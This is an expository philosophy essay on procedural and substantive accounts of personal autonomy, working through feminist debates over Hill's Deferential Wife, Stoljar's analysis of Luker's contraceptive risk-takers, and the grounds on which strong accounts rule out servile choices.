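# Strong and weak substantive accounts of personal autonomy

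## What does it mean for an account of autonomy to be substantive?

Personal autonomy means governing one's own choices and life. Since the 1970s, most philosophers writing about it have explained it by how a person reaches her decisions. On their view, she governs herself if she has thought about what she wants and endorses it. Others think this is not enough. A woman might reflect calmly, conclude that her own wishes count for very little, and live accordingly, and it is not obvious that she is then governing her own life. Substantive accounts of autonomy add a requirement about what a person chooses, how she regards herself, or how much power she actually has. Much of this work comes from feminist philosophers, who wanted to explain how oppression can damage a person's autonomy even when nobody is coercing her.

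The word "autonomy" has an older use in ethics. For Immanuel Kant it meant the will's giving the moral law to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reserves the term "moral autonomy" for this, and "personal autonomy" for a trait that people can show in any part of their lives, including the parts where morality is silent. Somebody can decide for herself to become a chess professional, or for that matter a burglar. Freedom is different again. On the usual division, freedom concerns whether anything stops a person from acting on her desires, and autonomy concerns whether the desires are her own to begin with. A prisoner who longs to go home is unfree, but the longing is his. (Some substantive accounts blur this line on purpose, because they make outside constraints part of the story about autonomy.)

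Moral responsibility, or fitness for praise and blame, is also distinct from autonomy, though writers have sometimes conflated them. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up admiring his father and adopts his values completely. Wolf thinks that such an upbringing destroys the capacity to tell right from wrong, so JoJo is neither free nor responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* suggests more cautiously that the upbringing may excuse JoJo from full blame while his acts remain his own.

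### Procedural accounts and content-neutrality

On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person formed or endorsed it in the right way. Lee (2023), in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy*, describes three well-known versions. Harry Frankfurt's version compares levels of desire. Someone who eats cake because she wants it does so autonomously if she also wants that desire to move her, but not if she wishes the craving would go away. Frankfurt later added that she must back the desire wholeheartedly. Gerald Dworkin required a standing capacity to step back from one's desires and accept or change them, as well as "procedural independence", meaning that no undue influence, such as brainwashing, threats or misinformation, has disrupted the process. On John Christman's historical version, a desire is a person's own if she would not feel alienated from it if she reflected on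 how she came to have it.

These tests place no limit on what a person can choose or value autonomously, so accounts that rely on them are called content-neutral. One sister may keep her parents' faith and the other may leave it, and both can pass. Defenders of content-neutrality want to distinguish ruling oneself from choosing rightly, because people make bad choices that are their own. They also want a concept of autonomy that suits people of different cultures and ways of life, and that gives nobody a pretext for overruling them.

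### The Deferential Wife

Much of the dispute concerns a character Thomas Hill invented in "Servility and Self-Respect", an essay in The Monist's *Women's Liberation* issue (1973). Hill imagines a wife whose life revolves around pleasing her husband. She goes by his taste when she shops for clothes, lets him decide who comes to dinner, and has sex whenever he feels like it. When a more attractive job for him means a new city, she moves willingly, and treats her own friendships and feelings about where to live as insignificant by comparison. He does not defer to her in any area of life in return. She believes that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She mostly does not form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Hill meant her as an example of servility, which he later explained in *Self-respect reconsidered* (2012)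 as a failure to appreciate one's equal basic rights.

The deferential wife seems to pass the procedural tests. She wants to please her husband, and she seems to want to be a woman who wants that. Andrea Westlund points out that she is strikingly unambivalent about her role, as Frankfurt's wholeheartedness requires. Nobody has hypnotised or threatened her. She might also pass Christman's test, because she might look back on a girlhood full of lessons in being a good wife and feel grateful for them. Paul Benson raised this kind of objection against Christman with a different example, a successful student who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". Benson argued that a person who has absorbed a norm deeply enough would probably not have resisted it even if she could have watched it taking hold of her.

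Many readers still cannot accept that the wife governs herself. The plainest reason is that her husband seems to govern her, since his wishes settle what she does and even what she cares about. A society that expects women to be servile will also produce women who want to be. Her endorsement of her desire to serve may therefore come from the same training as the desire, which would make it poor evidence that the desire is hers. Susan Babbitt goes further, arguing that habitual servility defines this woman's sense of self and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self.

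Not everyone shares the reaction. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, lists philosophers on both sides. Some judge that a woman who has reflected on wifely submission and endorses it can be autonomous, while others think that any account with this result must be wrong. Hill's wording also complicates the case, because a woman who tends not to form interests of her own may have done little reflecting, and a procedural account can deny that she is autonomous for that reason alone. The harder case is a wife who has interests of her own, has thought about them carefully, and still puts them second. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, attributes the continuing dispute over autonomy at least partly to this paradox and the older, related paradox of the willing slave. *The Deferential Wife Revisited* (2010) addresses the separate question of whether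 anyone may blame the wife for her servility, and rejects two arguments for excusing her.

### Strong, weak and socio-relational accounts

One response is to say that nobody can choose subservience autonomously. Benson's *Feminist Intuitions and the Normative Substance of Autonomy* (2005) gives the standard definition of this type of view. On a strong substantive account, the contents of the preferences or values that people can form or act on autonomously "are subject to direct normative constraints". "Normative" here means having to do with what one ought to want, or what is worth wanting. Whether the wife's preference is autonomous then depends on its content, regardless of how she came by it or how carefully she weighed it.

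Weak substantive accounts bring values in indirectly, usually by requiring certain attitudes toward oneself, such as self-trust or self-respect. They do not rule out any preference because of its content. In principle, a wife who prefers to serve her husband could count as autonomous if she does so with a secure sense of her own worth. She does not count as autonomous if she serves him because she thinks she matters less, however good her reasoning is.

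On socio-relational accounts, autonomy depends on a person's social position. On Marina Oshana's, the best known of them, a person is autonomous only if she has actual power and authority over the important matters in her life. The wife lacks autonomy because she *is* subservient, whether or not she wants to be. Since her preferences are irrelevant, this is not a strong account in Benson's sense, although the two kinds of account are often on the same side in debates about autonomy.

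None of these views has to include self-sufficiency as an ideal. The term "substantive independence" can cause confusion here, because the literature uses it sometimes for freedom from other people's constraint and sometimes for relying on nobody. Relying on nobody was the ideal of the self-made man, which made many feminists suspicious of autonomy. An account can require self-respect, or even rule out servitude, and still allow that autonomous people rely on their families and devote much of their lives to caring for others.

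Two other distinctions are independent of this classification. The first is between causal and constitutive social conditions. Hardly anyone denies that other people affect how autonomous we become. Parents and teachers help a child to make up her own mind, and years of contempt can undo their work. These conditions are causal because they help or hinder autonomy, while autonomy itself consists in something else, such as a capacity to reflect. A constitutive condition is part of what autonomy is. Suppose two women have exactly the same thoughts, feelings and skills, but only one can leave her marriage. If social conditions matter only as causes, the two are equally autonomous, because their different circumstances have not affected their minds. On Oshana's account, they are not equally autonomous, because some social conditions are constitutive.

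Whether an account is procedural or substantive does not settle whether it treats social conditions as causes of autonomy or as part of what autonomy is (a constitutive account). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on feminist perspectives gives several examples. Westlund's account is content-neutral, but the entry classifies it as constitutive because it defines autonomy by a readiness to answer to other people for one's commitments. Khader disagrees because Westlund requires only the disposition to answer, not an actual questioner. Weak substantive accounts differ from one another on this point. Trudy Govier makes a causal claim, that a person needs self-trust in order to reflect and that the way others treat her can erode it. Carolyn McLeod requires *justified* self-trust, so whether a person is autonomous depends on her actual competence as well as her confidence. Strong substantive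 accounts are constitutive because they require an autonomous preference to match something outside the person's psychology, such as what morality permits.

The other distinction is between local and global autonomy. Local autonomy belongs to a single choice or preference, and global autonomy to a person over a stretch of her life. Addicted smokers are the stock example, since they may run their lives well enough but have no control over their smoking. Dworkin objected to Frankfurt's test partly because it is local, and looked for a condition that applies to persons over time. Oshana's account is also global, so she can allow that an enslaved person has local autonomy over particular desires. But a constitutive account can also be local. On Susan Brison's account, a choice is autonomous only if the person has a wide enough range of significant options when she makes it.

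Some disagreements about the Deferential Wife shrink once it is clear whether the question is about the autonomy of a single choice or of her whole life. Her choice of a grey suit for her husband might be entirely her own even if the course of her life is not. Marilyn Friedman, who defends a procedural account, thinks that a preference for subservience can meet the threshold for autonomy if it reflects the woman's deepest commitments, but that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects the norms behind that preference. Philosophers have not settled how verdicts on single choices combine into a verdict on a whole life.

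Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line between strong and weak accounts. The dispute concerns views that require normative competence, a capacity to recognise the norms that apply to one's conduct and to judge one's options by them. Wolf's view requires this capacity, which JoJo lacks, and so did Benson's early work. Benson classes such views as weak, and the Stanford entry follows him, because someone able to tell good from bad may fail to use that ability well and choose the bad. The requirement therefore rules out no particular content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* instead classes both Wolf's view and Benson's early view as strong, though it cites the same 1991 article by Benson once as a strong account and once as a weak one. Lee also calls Natalie Stoljar's version strong. Stoljar argues that women who act on oppressive norms of femininity are not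 autonomous, and on Lee's reading she requires people to identify such norms and exclude them from their decisions.

This disagreement is partly about labels, but the accounts also differ in what they require. If autonomy requires only the ability to recognize an oppressive norm, a woman can have that ability, follow the norm, and still be autonomous. If she must keep the norm out of her deliberation, no preference based on it can be autonomous, which limits the content of autonomous preferences. Below, "strong" has Benson's meaning. An account that requires a capacity is weak, and Stoljar's is strong only to the extent that it disqualifies preferences because of the norms they rest on.

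### What the concept is for

Since intuitions about cases like the wife's conflict, Khader proposes to judge accounts of autonomy by how well they serve the purposes for which people use the concept. The most familiar purpose is to identify whose decisions others must respect. If a competent adult refuses an operation, the surgeon may argue with her but may not go ahead, and the usual explanation is that the decision was hers to make. This use seems to require an undemanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy distinguishes the basic status from the ideal, and any plausible account of the basic status has to include most adults. But the entry makes an exception for people with debilitating pathologies and for those under oppressive conditions, and the second group includes the people about whom procedural and substantive theorists disagree.

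Autonomy is also an ideal of character. Its requirements can be much stricter in this sense, because people can aim at an ideal that few or none of them may reach. Feminists have had their own reasons for valuing this ideal. A person who knows what she values, and can imagine herself in another role, is more likely to question the role she has and to notice when somebody is dominating her.

The remaining use of the concept of autonomy is to help explain what is wrong with oppression. Substantive accounts look strongest here, because they allow us to criticise an arrangement that involves no force and has the victim's approval. Benson reports that many feminists had rejected the concept for its masculine associations but returned to it because it was too useful to give up. They then disagreed about how much substantive content it should have. Some argued that only an account with values built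 in could explain how gender socialisation impairs autonomy. Others replied that such an account prescribes commitments to people who are supposedly free to choose their own.

An account that does well at one of these tasks can do badly at another. If the Deferential Wife is not autonomous, it is easier to say what was wrong with her upbringing but harder to explain why a well-meaning relative who wants to get her out of the marriage should accept her refusal.

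## Why would following an oppressive norm make a choice less one's own?

The Deferential Wife is an invented character, so readers who disagree about her can each imagine a biography that supports their view. In "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition" (2000), Natalie Stoljar instead uses the cases of real women whom a sociologist had interviewed about their decisions. Stoljar argues that these women did not decide autonomously, that procedural accounts have to say they did, and that the norms they acted on must therefore be what made their decisions non-autonomous. Her argument rests on what she calls the feminist intuition, which Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, quotes as the idea that "preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity cannot be autonomous".

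A norm of femininity is a standard for how women should behave, or for what gives a woman worth. For a preference to be "influenced" by such a norm, the norm must do more than help cause it. Suppose a girl trains as an engineer mainly to defy her father, who thinks that ladies don't do that kind of work. His norm helped cause her preference, but nobody would call the preference any less hers. Stoljar is concerned with women who have internalized a norm, meaning they have come to accept it as their own standard and act on it. When the norm helps hold their own group down, this is internalized oppression.

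### Luker's contraceptive risk-takers

In *Taking Chances* (1975), the sociologist Kristin Luker wanted to explain why middle-class, seemingly well-adjusted women had unwanted pregnancies and then abortions. The women she studied knew how to use contraception and could get it. According to *‘We view that as contraceptive failure’*, an article on Scottish reproductive healthcare, Luker was arguing against the medical assumption that such women must be ignorant or "self-destructive and irrational". She thought that doctors considered the harms of an unplanned pregnancy but played down the drawbacks of contraception, which can include side effects, repeated visits to clinicians, and damage to a woman's relationships or how she sees herself. On Luker's account, a woman weighs these drawbacks and risks pregnancy. Her reasoning is rational given what she takes her interests to be, though it often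 rests on "faulty data".

Stoljar looked at what the women were weighing. Lee lists the norms in the interviews, some of which gave the women reasons against using contraception. Under these norms, a woman should not have an active sex life or sex before marriage, and it is unseemly for her to plan or initiate sex. Anyone who believes this will find it awkward to keep contraceptives at home, because that amounts to planning for sex. Under other norms, pregnancy had value in itself. Childbearing was thought to make a woman worthier, a woman who could not have children was considered not worth marrying, and it was considered normal for a woman to bargain for marriage by proving her fertility to a man or his family.

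Luker cited the women's reasons to show that they were not irrational. Stoljar can agree, because a person can reason well from a norm she ought not to have accepted.

### How the women pass the procedural tests

Stoljar considers five conditions from procedural accounts and concludes that Luker's subjects would meet all of them. Lee accepts this result without going through the conditions one at a time. A woman who skips contraception because she would feel ashamed to prepare for sex, for example, might meet them all.

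She can know herself well. She knows that she wants to sleep with her boyfriend, that she does not want a baby, and that she hates to look prepared. Luker's subjects could evidently explain this to an interviewer. Her beliefs and desires are also consistent if she thinks that one night carries a small risk and that her modesty is worth it. Charles (2006), in *The Limits of ‘Autonomy’ for Feminist Theory*, notes that John Christman requires no more rationality than this. Christman refuses to require that beliefs fit the evidence, because that would deny autonomy to people who act on considered and consistent reasons.

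The woman may also endorse her motive, since she wants modesty to restrain her. Christman's 1991 test also requires that she did not resist the development of her desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. She meets this condition if she thinks her mother was right to teach her modesty. The remaining condition excludes factors that inhibit reflection, and an ordinary upbringing without threats or hypnosis does not obviously contain any.

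Stoljar also doubts that requiring self-worth would change the verdict. Paul Benson proposed that a free agent must regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct by standards she thinks others may properly apply to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who has embraced an oppressive standard may be confident that she can answer for her conduct by it.

Nobody applied these tests to Luker's subjects, so we can only conjecture that any particular one of them would have passed. This barely weakens the argument, because the procedural conditions are insufficient if even one possible woman could meet them all and still not be autonomous. But only the feminist intuition supports the claim that such a woman is not autonomous. Someone who doesn't share it can agree that she passes every test and conclude that she made her own decision.

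Stoljar explains the intuition by arguing that the norms are false. A woman who thinks motherhood makes her worthier has a false belief about her value, and because she has internalized the norm, she cannot see that it is false. She lacks normative competence, which on Lee's account of Stoljar requires both true beliefs and the ability to reflect critically on one's decisions.

A false norm can influence a woman even when she is able to see that it is false. She may know that there is nothing shameful about carrying a condom and still leave it at home because she would be embarrassed to produce it. She meets a requirement of competence, but by the feminist intuition her choice is not autonomous, because the norm still influences her preference. Judging autonomy by the content of the norm also rules out more choices than Stoljar's example suggests. A devout woman who abstains from sex before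 marriage acts on one of the norms on the list. If the norm's content is enough to make the risk-taker's choice non-autonomous, then the abstainer's choice is non-autonomous too, although many people would consider her a model of self-control.

### Bargaining without false beliefs

Elizabeth Sperry, in *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013), accuses Stoljar of generalizing about the women without looking closely enough at how each of them decided. She describes six ways a choice can relate to desires deformed by oppression, and argues that they have different consequences for autonomy. In one of her readings of Luker's interviews, a woman might risk pregnancy because she believes that fertility would make her a "real woman". In another, she might not believe this herself but know that the men she could marry do. As Lee reports, Sperry adds that women in the 1960s had powerful economic and social reasons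 to marry, so they had to take men's values into account whether or not they shared them. The second woman is not mistaken about her own worth, and she has correctly judged what she would have to risk to find a husband.

Some of the reasons given in the interviews do not seem to involve a norm of femininity. One woman stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility was spoiling sex for her. Sperry regards her decision as a protest against deformed desires. Luker's remark about faulty data also supports Stoljar less than it might seem to. A woman who underestimates her chance of conceiving has a false belief about biology, and such beliefs are common among people nobody would call oppressed.

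A survey from the same decade gives some idea of how much the norms mattered. In *The Causes of Unwanted Pregnancy*, Irons (1977) compared four groups of thirty women: effective users of contraception, women having a first abortion, women having a repeat abortion, and women carrying an unwanted or problem pregnancy to term. Knowledge of contraception was not a critical factor. The women having abortions differed significantly from the effective users only in being more "sexually regulated", or less liberated about sex. The women carrying their pregnancies to term had less feminist attitudes than all the other groups. These results fit Stoljar's claim about norms of sexual modesty. They give less support to her claim about motherhood and worth, because the women having abortions, who were like Luker's subjects, did not differ significantly from the effective users in their views on women's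 roles. A difference between groups cannot show what moved any one woman, and Irons questioned the women after the fact.

Lee points out that Sperry still allows for some women who really have internalized the norms, and Stoljar's account could be right about them. But Khader observes in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* that people who have internalized an oppressive norm are hard to tell apart from people who merely act on it, especially across differences of culture and power. The woman who believes in proving her fertility behaves the same way as the woman who is humouring her fiancé's family.

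### Benson's student

Benson's example of a student who feels bad about herself because she lacks the right look suits Stoljar's argument better. The student is eighteen, has many friends and an active life, and spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. If she did this only to get the rewards that pretty women get, she might resent the effort and expense, but she would have no reason to think less of herself.

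Benson accepts that the student may still make other choices autonomously, such as her choice of career, and that women may wear make-up autonomously while recognizing that the pressure to wear it is coercive. Charles points out that Benson restricts the reasons on which a woman can act autonomously, rather than her actions. Any woman can autonomously shave her legs, but not because she believes that her worth as a person depends on whether men find her attractive. Benson thinks that a girl who learns this belief early enough becomes unable to take seriously the reasons for seeing her appearance differently, though her intelligence may be unharmed.

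This is why Benson thinks that the student would pass Christman's historical test. She would have to judge her upbringing by her present standards, which that upbringing supplied. Even if a woman like her discovered that her training serves men's interests, Benson argues, she could add this fact to her other beliefs and consistently go on measuring herself by men's reactions. Christman's later test, which is based on alienation instead of resistance, seems open to the same objection. The student is unhappy with her hair, but she could reflect at length on the history of the standard by which she judges it without turning against that standard.

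Christman accepts that on his theory people can be autonomous in wanting subservient or demeaning ways of life, because he thinks self-government has to be judged from the person's own point of view.

### Procedural replies

Other procedural theorists have tried to account for at least part of the intuition. Diana Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering what one is like, deciding what to be, and acting on it. An oppressive upbringing can damage these skills, which include introspection and imagination. The student may be less autonomous than her classmates because she cannot imagine being plain and content, whether or not her beliefs about beauty and worth are true. Marilyn Friedman argues that when a woman chooses under oppressive pressure, her choice is less likely to reflect what she really cares about. It still can, since everybody adapts to limited options of some kind.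 On both views, many preferences that rest on oppressive norms will be less autonomous than others, but neither Meyers nor Friedman accepts Stoljar's claim that such preferences cannot be autonomous.

Charles replies that this kind of explanation fails to single out oppressive norms. Boys internalize norms of masculinity as girls internalize norms of femininity, and those norms shape a man's imagination and his idea of himself just as thoroughly. She compares reflection to making chicken and dumplings. Arsenic does not interfere with the simmering or the straining, so a cook has to learn about poisons, not recipes, to understand why it should be left out. Similarly, to know which norms are harmful, we have to look beyond the process of reflection to the place those norms give a woman in society.

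Charles is right that a defect in reflection would not distinguish oppressed people from everyone else. But a procedural theorist doesn't have to distinguish them. If a man cannot imagine staying at home with his children, Meyers can say that he too lacks a skill that autonomy requires. This is a reasonable view about upbringing and autonomy, but it differs from the feminist intuition, which was about oppressive norms in particular.

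### Is the intuition about autonomy or about injustice?

Men with false beliefs about gender are also a problem for Stoljar's account. Lee borrows Meyers's example of the "unregenerate macho male", who has learned that a husband should overpower his wife and sometimes beat her to remind her of her place, and who respects himself for doing it. He cannot see that this norm is false, so by Stoljar's standard he lacks normative competence and is no more autonomous than the women in Luker's study. Lee finds this implausible. The account was meant to explain what oppression does to its victims, but it implies the same conclusion about their oppressors.

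To fix this, Lee takes social standing into account. A woman who insists on contraception may get a reputation for sleeping around and lose her chance of a good marriage. If the macho male stops hitting his wife, the worst he can usually expect is that some people will think him soft. Since he risks less by rejecting his norm, Lee concludes that he is more autonomous than she is, and more liable to blame.

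This is a plausible account of who has more control over his or her life, but Stoljar was asking whether a particular preference is a person's own. Lee is explicitly asking what makes somebody autonomous overall, and the two questions can have different answers. The man may have great power over his life and still have accepted his opinions about wives uncritically. A bad reputation also harms a woman who has internalized nothing, such as Sperry's clear-eyed bargainer. So if that harm is what reduces the risk-taker's autonomy, her false belief is not.

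Khader uses a similar comparison to argue that autonomy is the wrong concept for the problem. In her example, a girl has reflected on and accepted the view that married women should not earn an income, and a boy believes that he should earn one because he is a boy. Both learned these beliefs through ordinary socialization. The girl's belief is worse for her because she had the bad luck to grow up among norms that devalue her group. Khader finds it strange to call the boy autonomous and the girl not, and would rather call the girl's situation unjust. Charles reaches a related conclusion, although she shares the feminist intuition. She thinks the intuition arises because the norms subordinate women to men, and not only because they are false. But she also thinks that a theory that judges choices by such outside standards is no longer a theory of self-government, and she proposes to stop calling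 it a theory of autonomy.

Stoljar could consistently insist that the boy is not autonomous either. But then autonomy would depend on whether the norm is false, and a great many people would fail to govern themselves whenever they acted on a mistaken view of what matters. If autonomy depends instead on whether the norm is subordinating, the girl and the boy do differ, because her norm wrongs her. But a person can wrong herself, or go along with a wrong that others do to her, by her own decision. The account still has to explain why the injustice of a norm would make the person who follows it less self-governing.

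That connection is easier to make for some norms than for others. The student's belief about her looks is false and unfair to her, and it makes her opinion of herself depend on what men think, but it does not put anyone else in charge of her decisions. The Deferential Wife believes that her interests count for less than her husband's, which comes much closer to putting him in charge of her decisions.

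## Which choices do strong accounts rule out, and on what ground?

Defenders of strong accounts agree that nobody can autonomously choose to be servile, but they disagree about why. Some think that a servile choice rests on a mistake about one's own moral standing. Others object that it is bad for the person, that it comes from internalized oppression, or that it gives up the autonomy she used to make it. These grounds are easy to confuse because all of them seem to apply to the Deferential Wife, but they rule out different choices in other people's cases, and some are easier to defend than others.

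Consider Helen, a capable adult who resolves always to obey her husband, Mark. She has a profession and savings of her own, and Mark has never threatened her. These details matter because many women accept a deferential role only because their other options are worse. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, compares a woman in that position to someone who hands her purse to a mugger. The problem is her situation, and there may be nothing wrong with her values. Helen, by contrast, has thought about her choice, is content, and would obey Mark whatever her other options were.

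### Mistakes about one's worth and one's interests

Thomas Hill's explanation of servility suggests that a choice is not autonomous if it rests on a false view of one's own moral standing. Anita Superson defends a similar idea in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005). She criticizes the theory that it is rational to satisfy whatever desires one has. Defenders often add an "informed desire" test, which counts only the desires a person would have with full information and without psychosis. Superson argues that slavish desires can pass this test, so she adds a requirement, inspired by Kant, that a person who appreciates her equal worth could rationally adopt the desire. This requirement concerns rationality, and people often do irrational things autonomously. But as Elizabeth Sperry reports in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, Superson also holds that deformed desires cannot be a person's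 own.

Whether Helen meets this condition depends on why she obeys. If she thinks Mark's wishes count for more because she matters less, she is wrong about her standing and her choice is not autonomous. But suppose she considers herself his equal. She is tired of arguing, thinks one of them should have the last word, and lets Mark have it because he cares more about having it. Unless obedience itself implies inferiority, she has made no mistake about her worth.

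A follower of Hill could answer that nobody who really appreciated her equal worth would make such an arrangement permanent. But in *Substantively Constrained Choice and Deference* (2010), Jules Holroyd argues that neither Hill's appeal to self-respect nor Marcia Baron's defence of it explains what is troubling about some choices to defer. The version of Helen who only wants peace at home illustrates the difficulty. Many readers will find her life almost as disturbing as the other Helen's, because Mark still decides everything. If she has plenty of self-respect, a lack of it can't be what disturbs them. If Holroyd is right, autonomy might still require self-respect, but our unease about deferential wives would not be evidence that it does.

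Susan Babbitt holds that a choice is not autonomous, at least in a demanding sense, if it goes against the person's objective interests, meaning what is good for her whether or not she wants it. Babbitt thinks that the Deferential Wife has an interest in living autonomously. The same would be true of Helen, so her resolve fails Babbitt's condition whatever her reasons, even if she made it for the sake of peace.

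Philosophers often try to identify a person's interests by asking what she would choose if she knew enough. John Rawls's ideal reasoner reasons well about the means to her ends, has complete information, and can vividly imagine the consequences of her options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babbitt argues that the Deferential Wife would choose deference even under these conditions. She would know what would happen if she refused to follow her husband to a new city, and she could picture it, but she would still judge it as someone whose identity includes being inferior to men. She might see only a bad wife living alone. Babbitt concludes that the wife needs a conversion in her sense of self, so that servility no longer defines it, before she can choose what is in her interest.

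This seems right about some people, but Babbitt may underestimate what imagination can do. Diana Meyers discusses education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. Meyers thinks the successful programmes worked by engaging women's introspection and imagination. If so, either some women can come to question a deeply held norm without first becoming different people, or the conversion Babbitt has in mind is more ordinary than the word suggests.

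A harder problem is that conversions can go in either direction. A lawyer might join a sect, come to see obeying her husband as her calling, and look back on her career with pity. Babbitt would presumably say that the wife's conversion would free her to pursue her interests and that the lawyer's stopped her from pursuing hers. Babbitt cannot establish this by asking what each woman would choose with full information, because she has argued that a servile person's answer is unreliable. She needs a direct argument that an autonomous life is better for people, which makes her view perfectionist.

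### Internalized oppression and the surrender of autonomy

Charles (2010), in *How should feminist autonomy theorists respond to the problem of internalized oppression?*, builds a strong account on Natalie Stoljar's argument about oppressive norms. As Garnett reports it, Charles holds that a false belief undermines autonomy only if it tends to "lead to subordination" and to "perpetuate oppression". This condition is narrower than a ban on acting from false norms.

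Helen fails Charles's condition if she obeys Mark because she believes that wives should obey their husbands. That belief subordinates her to Mark, and by acting on it and perhaps teaching it to her daughters, she helps to keep other women subordinate. Suppose instead that Mark resolves always to obey Helen because he has decided that he is a fool and she is not. His belief may be just as false, and it subordinates him just as much, but it doesn't perpetuate a group's oppression, because husbands are not an oppressed group. Charles's condition therefore rules out Helen's choice but not Mark's, whereas Superson and Babbitt would treat the two alike. This difference is an advantage if the aim is to explain what oppression does to people, but it is awkward if the aim is to explain who is self-governing, since Helen would be running Mark's life just as he would have run hers.

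The remaining ground for ruling out a choice is that its content conflicts with the value of autonomy. The clearest statement of this ground comes from a critic, Marilyn Friedman, quoted in Charles's dissertation. Friedman describes substantive theorists as rejecting any choice to live in a thoroughly subordinated or servile way, even if it passes content-neutral tests. Helen's resolve seems an obvious example, whatever her reasons and whatever she thinks of herself. Friedman replies that autonomy is only one value among several. A woman may see that a decision will reduce her future autonomy and still value her marriage or her faith more.

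It also matters how much a person has to give up to break the rule. Helen could stop obeying Mark tomorrow, so in one sense she has surrendered nothing, whereas someone who sells herself into slavery cannot undo her choice. If reducing one's autonomy is enough to break the rule, it will exclude many ordinary commitments, such as taking a job under a strict manager. Walsh, who describes the puzzle as how a concept of choice can account for "the choice not to choose", proposes dropping limits on content and applying procedural conditions to a person's past, present and future. On an approach like this, one could ask whether Helen will still be able to reconsider her resolve in ten years, which seems a better question than whether obedience is a permissible thing to want.

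### The nun and the soldier

Few people would class a nun's vow of obedience quite as they class Helen's resolve. If the nun believes that she and her superior are equals before God, she makes no mistake about her standing, and Superson has no reason to object. Whether the vow meets Babbitt's condition depends on what is good for the nun. The vow is against her interests if she is always better off running her own life, but not if closeness to God matters more and the vow brings her closer. In the second case, we would have to settle whether God exists to know whether she chose autonomously.

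Charles's condition is also hard to apply to the nun. Monks take vows of obedience too, so obedience is not specifically a norm for women. But she may have learned as a girl that it especially suits women, and she may belong to a church that only men govern. A rule against giving up autonomy excludes her more clearly than any other condition does, because she has promised for life to let someone else decide where she lives and what work she does.

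A man who enlists in the army for four years need not consider himself inferior to his officers. If he joined for the pay and training, he has probably not internalized any oppression either. Whether enlisting was in his interests may depend on whether a war breaks out, which nobody could have known when he signed, and it would be strange if his autonomy that day depended on it. Yet he has given up more control than Helen in one respect, since she can change her mind at any time, while he would be punished for deserting. A rule against giving up control would therefore seem to rule out his enlistment more readily than her resolve, although hardly anyone thinks that volunteer soldiers cannot decide for themselves.

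A defender of the rule could limit it to surrenders that are general and lifelong. The soldier then passes, because his term ends and he has to obey only lawful orders. The nun still fails, even though her order requires a long period of preparation before final vows and she may have thought about hers very carefully. One could accept that she is not autonomous, but she is a better counterexample than Helen because fewer people have the intuition that something has gone wrong with her.

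### Choosing badly and choosing for oneself

Critics accuse strong theorists of confusing governing oneself with governing oneself well. If people are autonomous only when they choose what is moral or good for them, then nobody can make a bad choice autonomously. But a man who gambles away his savings against everyone's advice harms his own interests, and the decision is still his own. If his choice is autonomous and Helen's is not, the reason must be something other than that hers is bad.

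The best reply is that strong theorists exclude only a few choices. They can deny that anyone autonomously chooses servitude without claiming that autonomous people generally choose well. If Helen gambles, cheats on her taxes and quarrels with her sister, a strong theorist can accept that she does so autonomously. Charles can make this reply easily, because most bad choices do not rest on beliefs that subordinate anyone. Babbitt has more difficulty, because imprudent choices generally go against the person's interests. She would have to give special weight to the interest in living autonomously in order to exclude servitude but not gambling, and her condition would then come close to the rule against giving up autonomy.

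The reply shows that a strong account need not class most bad choices as non-autonomous, but Garnett argues that strong theorists must still explain what the few excluded choices have to do with self-government. He presents them with a dilemma. If governing oneself means being governed by one's true self, limits on content have no place in the theory, because human psychology is so varied and changeable that any attitude, including deference, might belong to somebody's deepest self. If false or servile values instead undermine autonomy even when they are part of the true self, strong theorists must explain why having such values is a failure to govern oneself, and not simply a misfortune or a mistake. Garnett agrees that being autonomous and recognising what is really valuable are both good, but he sees no reason so far to think that they are the same good.

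Garnett applies this to Charles. Helen's belief about wives may lead her to have less say over her life in future, but it does not follow that she lacks self-determination now, when she acts on the belief. Shortening the list of excluded beliefs does not justify that inference.

The idea that Helen gives up her autonomy is the most promising basis for an explanation, because it concerns who makes her decisions and does not depend on whether her values are correct. Garnett's own theory starts from this idea. He defines practical deference as a disposition to treat certain other people's desires as weighty reasons for action, whatever those desires are for. If Mark wants the front door painted black, Helen treats that as reason enough to paint it, even if she sees nothing good about a black door. Garnett distinguishes such deference from ordinary love and care and from taking an expert's advice.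 Deference puts one person under another's rule, so Helen's daily life is less autonomous than it might be.

But Garnett also concludes that the Deferential Wife's choice of that life can be perfectly autonomous. This explains the sense that she both is and is not governing herself, and it gives a plausible result for the nun, who can decide for herself to live under another's direction. The drawback is that he no longer supports the claim that nobody can choose servility autonomously. His remaining claim is about how autonomous a life of deference is, and it is easier to defend than any of the conditions on the choice.

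### Who can tell, and by what standard?

In *Dupes of Patriarchy*, Sperry questions how anyone could know that a particular woman is not autonomous. She complains that Stoljar generalizes about women, and she extends this complaint to Superson. Suppose a neighbour notices that Helen asks Mark's permission before she buys a coat. Helen might do this because she thinks she is inferior, because she wants to avoid a quarrel, or because Mark is dying and enjoys being consulted. Superson's and Charles's conditions depend on what Helen believes, which the neighbour cannot see. Sperry thinks we have to follow a woman's reasoning in its social setting and over time, and she takes this to favour procedural or weak substantive accounts.

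Strong theorists can answer part of this. A theory of what autonomy is does not also have to give neighbours a way to test for it. Procedural theorists need evidence about Helen's mind too, since nobody can tell just by watching her whether she has reflected on her wish to obey or would feel alienated from it if she knew its history.

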